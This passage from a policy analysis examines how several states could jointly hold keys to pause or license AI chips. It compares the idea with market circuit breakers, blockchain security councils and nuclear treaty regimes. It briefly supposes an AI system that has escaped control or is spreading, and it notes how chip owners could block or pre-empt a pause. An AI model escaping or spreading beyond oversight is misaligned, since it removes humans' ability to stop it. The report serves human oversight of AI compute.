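An asymmetric design lets a few keyholders pause chips quickly but requires more of them to agree to extend the pause. Suppose nine states hold keys, and any three can pause named chips for up to 72 hours. The chips then restart unless six states confirm the pause, and each confirmation lasts at most 30 days. If the states deadlock, the owner can use the chips again. Guidance that Michael Lewellen co-wrote for security councils also recommends different thresholds, with a simple majority to pause and more signatures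 to change the software.

If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each state, it has about a 0.8% chance of being able to impose the short pause and about a one-in-a-million chance of being able to extend it.

It is technically awkward to make a pause expire automatically. If the chips restart after 72 hours unless they receive a confirmation of the pause, an owner can block the confirmation by disconnecting them from the network. If the chips stay off until they receive a new licence, a group whose signatures are required can prolong the pause by refusing to sign.

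The time limit could instead be built into the issuers' signing machines. Each state's sealed machine would renew licences automatically, stop for 72 hours if three states ordered a pause, and then resume unless six states had confirmed the pause. A state could still unplug its own machine, so enough others would have to keep running. Licences would also have to be short, because a 72-hour break in renewals would stop all chips with daily licences but only 43% of those with staggered weekly ones. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out a detailed design for disablement that requires several jurisdictions to agree.

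The first pause also has to last long enough for the larger group to decide. Lido, a service that manages deposited cryptocurrency, chose 21 days for its emergency pause. Its forum proposal, *CircuitBreaker*, allows time for a five-day vote, a second one if the first fails, a four-day waiting period, and a week for analysis and preparation. Governments might need as long, but three weeks without its chips could ruin a business. A 72-hour limit is realistic only if the states agree in advance what evidence they need and who can approve a confirmation.

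### Stock-market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day.

The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examines four trading halts in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March the index reached the 7% limit one second after the market opened, and it still ended the day down 12%. The group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were partly judging their own rules.

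China introduced a stricter version in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt after a 5% move and a full closure after 7%. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016), from a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that the rule closed the market within half an hour on 7 January. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, saying it had amplified volatility. One disputed explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the halt. A data centre owner who expected a pause might similarly rush to copy a model elsewhere.

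Market-wide circuit breakers are hard to abuse because they trigger at a published threshold and halt trading for everyone. Chips could automatically enforce a numerical cap on training, but there is no agreed numerical test for whether an AI system has escaped control. Somebody has to make that judgment, and they can also choose whose chips to disable.

### Security councils

Blockchain security councils are a closer comparison, because their members use their own judgement.

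| Network or service | Who can start a pause | How long it lasts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKsync | 3 of 8 members, or 6 of 8 | 12 hours, or 7 days | No freeze reported from August 2024 to September 2025 |
| Lido | A committee assigned to each contract | 21 days at present | Its predecessor went unused for three years |
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 members | No fixed limit | Froze stolen funds in April 2026 |

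ZKsync's *Schedule 3* most resembles the nine-state design. Once the council has used both its short and long freezes, it cannot start another until six council members, five members of a second body and three signers from a foundation approve an emergency upgrade. Six council members must also agree to end a freeze early, so three can start a freeze that the other five cannot end. This is tolerable for 12 hours, but over 72 hours a simple majority should be able to restart the chips.

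According to Lido, its earlier pause system required three of six committee members to agree, and a pause ended automatically unless token-holders voted to extend it. In the newer system, a committee that pauses a contract immediately loses its power over that contract until a full vote restores it (Lido's *CircuitBreaker* documentation). The committee can't move money or change the software, and it also loses its power if it doesn't periodically prove it is still active.

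The Security Council of Arbitrum, another Ethereum network, has used its emergency powers in response to a theft. On 18 April 2026, attackers took about $292 million from a service called KelpDAO, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. About two days later, the council froze some $70 million of the proceeds. According to its public notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly changed the network's software so that it could transfer funds in the thief's name. This was a general power over the software, more like a firmware-signing key than a pause button. Several token-holders praised the result but asked for published rules on when the council could do it again.

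The Arbitrum freeze had no end date. Releasing the money required several steps, including a three-day delay and another stage of 14 to 16 days, according to Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order*. Meanwhile, lawyers for people with court judgments against North Korea and Iran served a restraining notice on the funds, and a court later allowed the vote on moving them to proceed (The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*). An automatic 72-hour limit would have avoided the delay and the legal dispute, but it would also have returned the money to the thief, because a pause that expires protects owners whether or not they are guilty.

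### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its protection software. CrowdStrike wanted to detect new attack techniques quickly, so it sent the update to all customers at once instead of in stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

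Many of the computers crashed at every restart before they could download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

Those computers were stopped by accident, but a mistaken chip shutdown could have similar effects, especially if each chip needed a new licence before it could restart. Key-holders should therefore practise restarting chips as well as stopping them. They could also stop 1% of the named chips first and spend an hour checking that they had the right ones. An hour's delay would matter little for most treaty breaches, but could be too long if an AI system was spreading.

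### Repeated pauses, false alarms and bad timing

Three states could try to make a 72-hour pause permanent by calling another whenever one ended. Allowing each group of three only one pause a year would still allow 252 days of pauses, because nine states can form 84 such groups. If each state could join only one pause a year, there could be at most three pauses, or nine days.

Waiting periods give weaker protection. When OpenZeppelin (2024) audited ZKsync, the council could freeze the network for seven days and repeat the freeze after two weeks. It could therefore have kept the network frozen for a third of the time if the two weeks ran from the end of each freeze, or half if they ran from the start.

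Frequent pauses are not always abusive. On 6 November 2026, South Korea's stock exchange used its circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). That halt lasted 20 minutes. Ten halts of that length would total a little over three hours, whereas ten 72-hour pauses would stop a data centre for a month in total.

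False alarms could easily outnumber real emergencies. Suppose states call two mistaken pauses a year and one real emergency happens every ten years. If each pause stops 100,000 chips, the 20 mistakes would cost $288 million in idle hardware. That is worth spending if the one useful pause saves many lives, but not if it only catches a company slightly exceeding a training limit. The fast procedure should therefore be reserved for the gravest dangers.

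The Lido proposal *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* argues that a false alarm does limited harm because it stops only withdrawals, and only temporarily. The same argument works for chips if the pause covers one suspect cluster, but not if it covers a whole country. False alarms also use up the states' yearly allowances. After two false alarms in one year, only three of the nine states could still call a short pause, and all three would have to agree.

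A time limit on emergency shutdowns gives little protection if someone chooses the moment carefully. Three states could pause a rival's chips on the Friday before a Sunday election and let them restart on Monday, probably before any court had ruled.

The agreement could require six signatures from the start for any pause near an election in the target's country. But an owner planning a forbidden training run could then schedule it close to an election.

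War is an even harder case, because a state at war has more reason to break a training limit and more reason to fear a shutdown. It would probably demand an exemption for military chips, which would prevent shutdowns from stopping some of the most dangerous breaches. Shortening the pause would not help much, because 12 hours could be too long for an army but would only slightly delay a 12-day training run.

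## International bodies as key-holders, and whether states would accept them

Shared control of AI chips requires states that are willing to give up some control over their own chips in return for some control over everyone else's. Each state would also have to believe that the others were doing the same.

### The main proposals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses nuclear governance as a model for AI. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that members followed them and help members benefit from AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states that produce advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, would refuse to export large quantities to any country the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly restricts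 nuclear exports to states that accept IAEA safeguards.

The agreement would need only a few producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Beijing would reject any treaty that Taiwan signed as a state, but the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a member, so negotiators could probably find a similar arrangement.

The main penalty is the loss of future supplies, which can be imposed without a key. In a later phase, Belfield would consider chips that need continuing signatures from "a counterparty" to keep working. If the producing states chose that counterparty, importers would depend on a group of suppliers instead of a single one.

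Scher and Thiergart describe verification that needs no licence keys. Their report proposes that international inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. The data centre would also keep a record of what its chips did, and verifiers would rerun a sample of that work in a facility both sides trusted. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. For example, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million H100-hours at peak speed. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If it accounts for 95% of them, the other 3.6 million are too few for such a run that month, but the unexplained hours would add up to enough over eight months.

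Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes combines special verification hardware in data centres with a jointly verified data centre that checks the results without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

Aarne and Petrie compare two agreements based on flexHEGs. In one, the chips only produce evidence, and states retaliate against anyone who breaks the rules or stops reporting. In the other, the chips enforce a ruleset that the approving states have signed.

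| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who holds keys | Who checks the facts | What happens if a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement with an AI agency | The agency sets standards; producing states set export conditions | An unnamed counterparty, if chips need signatures | The agency, helped by a chip register and audits | It stops receiving new chips |
| Inspections (Scher and Thiergart) | The member states | Nobody needs a licence key | International inspectors | The inspectors go home and the chips keep running |
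| Data-centre verification (Harack and colleagues) | The member states | If chips need licences: the state itself, the other side, or both | Verification hardware and a jointly verified data centre | It may lose the use of its chips if the other side issues the licences |
| FlexHEGs for verification only | The member states | Nobody can stop a chip | The added processors, inspectors and intelligence agencies | Its chips keep running and the others retaliate |
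| FlexHEGs with an enforced ruleset | The approving states | The same states | The same, plus a body that oversees production | Its existing chips still obey the rules |

### Which mechanisms suit which agreement

Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how ready they are and how well they suit four settings.

| Setting | Mechanisms that suit it best | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Cloud providers' records, customer identity checks, licences required by law | Mostly in use or close to it |
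| Agreement between two states | Location checks, attestation, export controls, remote disablement | Mixed |
| Treaty with a verification body | On-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, flexHEGs, off-switches, inspections | Mostly needs research, except inspections |
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud providers' records and access controls | Mostly in use |

According to Ansari, remote disablement suits an agreement between two states because it gives leverage after a chip has been sold, but its political feasibility depends on whether both states can share the authority to use it. Others have proposed such sharing, but nobody has designed it in detail. Ansari does not model which governments would support or oppose each mechanism, so the ratings measure suitability, not acceptance.

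Time is also short. Ansari estimates that between about 2032 and 2036, chipmaking could become too widespread for these mechanisms to work. If development began in January 2027 and took as long as Ansari's sources expect, the mechanisms would be in wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Even the fastest programme would be too late if chipmaking spread that far by the earliest date in Ansari's range.

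Ansari therefore wants governments to begin with domestic rules, then make bilateral agreements, and eventually a treaty, the sequence Ansari says nuclear weapons followed. But the multilateral Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first US–Soviet limits on missiles.

### Voting and deadlock

The IAEA and the UN Security Council are the obvious models for a body that holds keys, and they vote very differently.

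| | IAEA Board of Governors | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 35 | 15 |
| Votes needed | A majority of those voting, for most decisions | Nine, with no permanent member voting against |
| Who can block alone | Nobody | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States |
| Strongest step against a violator | Declare non-compliance and report it to the Security Council | Order sanctions or authorise force |

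The IAEA can reach a finding over the objections of great powers. In June 2025 its board voted 19 to 3 to declare Iran in breach of its obligations, with Russia and China opposed. States tolerate this partly because the board cannot switch off a reactor. If a majority of a similar board could stop the world's AI chips, the major powers would almost certainly demand vetoes.

When members of a body hold vetoes, the effect of a deadlock depends on whether existing arrangements lapse or continue by default. Both have happened at the Security Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed within weeks because it needed a new mandate each year, but the sanctions remained in force because they had no expiry date.

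UN sanctions normally require a Security Council vote. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the old sanctions would instead return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

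If the major powers deadlocked, chip licences that needed all their signatures would expire, as in the Iran procedure. A stop command that needed all their signatures would fail, like an ordinary Council resolution. The Iran case also shows that a voting rule does not ensure that the losing side accepts the result. A state can reject sanctions and keep trading, but it would have fewer ways to ignore a decision that had stopped its chips.

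### Inspection and withdrawal

States have been slow to accept international inspectors. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but it had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield points out that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the first agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar fears about inspectors in their data centres.

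North Korea shows what can happen when a state refuses inspectors and then leaves a treaty. In 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two suspicious sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only one day's notice remained. The Security Council did not sanction North Korea for leaving, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

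When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it kept its reactor and fuel. A state that left an agreement based on inspections or voluntary reporting would likewise keep all its working chips. Under an enforced ruleset, Aarne and Petrie expect a state with its own chip industry to leave gradually, by making new chips without the added unit. That could take years, which would give the other states time to react and keep the departing state dependent on them for much longer.

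### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to ask when an agreement would last. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if it doesn't, breaking it pays when

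W × (1 − c) × p > 1

If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement (W = 1.5) and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe (c = 10%), a state gains by breaking the agreement first only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%. The model probably overstates how stable agreements are, because it counts defeat as no better than catastrophe. Most governments would rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe, and giving defeat some value makes racing more attractive.

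Control over chips affects p. If both sides detect cheating quickly and can respond, the first mover's chance stays near 50%, and the agreement holds in the first example. Suppose one state can also stop the other's chips, which raises its chance to 95%. The left side of the formula is then about 1.28, so that state gains by breaking the agreement. The other state can work this out and may move first. A switch that only one side controls could therefore undo an agreement that both sides would otherwise keep.

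Aarne and Petrie think verification alone would probably be more stable than an enforced ruleset, because a state that secretly learned to bypass the ruleset would be racing against rivals whose chips still enforced it.

### Why the United States might share

The United States can already put pressure on Nvidia, so it needs a reason to let other states approve the company's firmware. The best reason is that Nvidia's key cannot control chips that Chinese companies design. If the United States wants to limit training in data centres that run on Chinese chips, it needs China's consent, and China will want something similar in return. Sharing control could also reassure foreign buyers who might otherwise choose another supplier.

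The offer of a share in the control of American chips will also be worth less to Beijing if Chinese chips improve.

The case against sharing is that the United States would be giving a rival a veto over a technology in which it leads. Aarne and Petrie expect leading and lagging states to want different promises. A leading state would rather promise not to use AI to threaten other states' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents, and otherwise keep its advantage. A lagging state would prefer a guarantee that the balance of power will not change much, perhaps through mutual vetoes over new training runs. The lagging state has the most leverage early on, before the gap widens.

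A narrower agreement would be easier to accept. Both states could apply the shared rules only to their largest training clusters, leaving out the chips that run banks, hospitals and armies. Each would still worry about what the other was doing outside those clusters, but neither could shut down the other's economy.

### Why China might accept, or refuse

China's regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected backdoors, so Beijing is unlikely to trust a foreign governance mechanism that its own engineers have not examined. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a detailed international review, with a stated reason for every design choice, would make it harder to hide a weakness. Very suspicious states might still insist on a completely new design.

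If the rival blocs cannot design a security processor together, each could make its own. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly approve a forbidden run, but either could stop the chip by building a fault into its processor.

Each bloc could instead build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have an incentive to make them as hard to open as possible. Aarne and Petrie would not have each bloc build the other's licence-checking processors, because a hidden flaw in one could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

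China might more readily accept a mechanism on Chinese-made chips if it alone held the keys, since that would increase its control over Chinese companies. But the United States would learn nothing from this arrangement. To reassure a rival, China would have to let foreigners help inspect its chip production and approve firmware, and it would presumably demand the same access to TSMC and Nvidia.

Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely because of general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to US export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could certify data centres in friendly countries, but it could not verify a limit that bound both leading AI powers.

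### What other states would gain

Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent new conditions on their chips. They could also benefit from location checks. The United States has restricted sales to some countries for fear that chips will end up in China, so a buyer that could prove where its chips were might get more. This gives Gulf states a strong reason to accept location checks, but only a weak reason to accept an off-switch under foreign control.

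European states have more bargaining power, because no one can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. The Dutch government could refuse to cooperate unless Europe gets a share of any key. Europe would then have a say over American and Chinese AI as well as its own.

Most smaller states have few advanced chips and nothing that the producers need. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these states act together as one approver. If every approver had to sign a new ruleset, the group's signature would count as much as the United States'. The major powers have little reason to offer this unless they want smaller states to help with inspections or to refuse to host secret data centres.

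### Four arrangements compared

The ranks below, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), are guesses based on each state's interests, not positions any government has taken. "Shared control" gives both the United States and China a veto over new rules. Location reports go to servers that several states run. Without a mechanism, the United States sells fewer chips to the Gulf.

| | American control | Shared control | Location reporting only | No mechanism |
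|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, if it mainly fears smuggling | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| United States, if it mainly fears dangerous AI | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| China, if it mainly fears American power | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| China, if it mainly fears dangerous AI | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gulf importer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| European state | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If China mainly fears American power, it would rather have no mechanism than any of the other options, though the other states could still adopt location reporting among themselves. If China and the United States both mainly fear dangerous AI, both rank shared control first. If only China mainly fears dangerous AI, both countries still prefer either shared control or location reporting to no mechanism, but they disagree about which is better. Location reporting would then be the natural first step, although it could not enforce a limit on training.

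China would never choose American control of the keys, and it is Europe's last choice too. American control appeals most to a government that cares about smuggling and expects no agreement with Beijing.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official statements in 2026 stop well short of verification. After a summit in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions inspections, chips or limits on training. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese government calls it AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the governments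 scheduled the next talks for November.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump's remarks put Washington closer to the first row of the table than to the second. Xi's remarks are too general to show whether China would accept foreign checks on its chips.

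An incident channel could still help, because key-holders would need a quick way to share evidence in an emergency.

### Chips already sold and chips made elsewhere

When any agreement took effect, millions of chips without the new mechanism would already exist. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, followed by inspections, and hope that owners would return some of the chips for conversion. Most of these chips are in large data centres owned by a limited number of companies, so the census should find the great majority of them. It would miss some, partly because a government could press its companies to falsify their records.

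Even a small gap in the census matters. If there were five million chips as powerful as an H100 and the census missed 2%, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. Aarne and Petrie would exempt consumer graphics cards, which are hard to recall and hard for states to collect in large numbers unnoticed.

A hidden stockpile becomes less useful over time for competing at the frontier. If frontier training keeps growing at its recent pace, a frontier run will be 64 times larger in three years, and the same 100,000 chips would take about two years to complete it. But if the treaty sets a fixed limit of 10^26 operations, the chips could exceed it as quickly as before.

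New chips from outside the agreement are a bigger problem, because their numbers can keep growing. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years if not decades from an independent supply chain. Ansari finds that more recent assessments conflict with one another. Some place China generations behind in key equipment, while another describes Chinese chips as close to recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own industry. A Secure Chips Agreement that excluded China could have the same effect, and exclusion would become a weaker threat as Chinese chips improved.

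Aarne and Petrie mention the more radical possibility of deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can make advanced chips alone. No state has a complete domestic supply chain for them today. Keeping it that way would make leaving an agreement harder, but the United States and China are both spending heavily to become less dependent on others.
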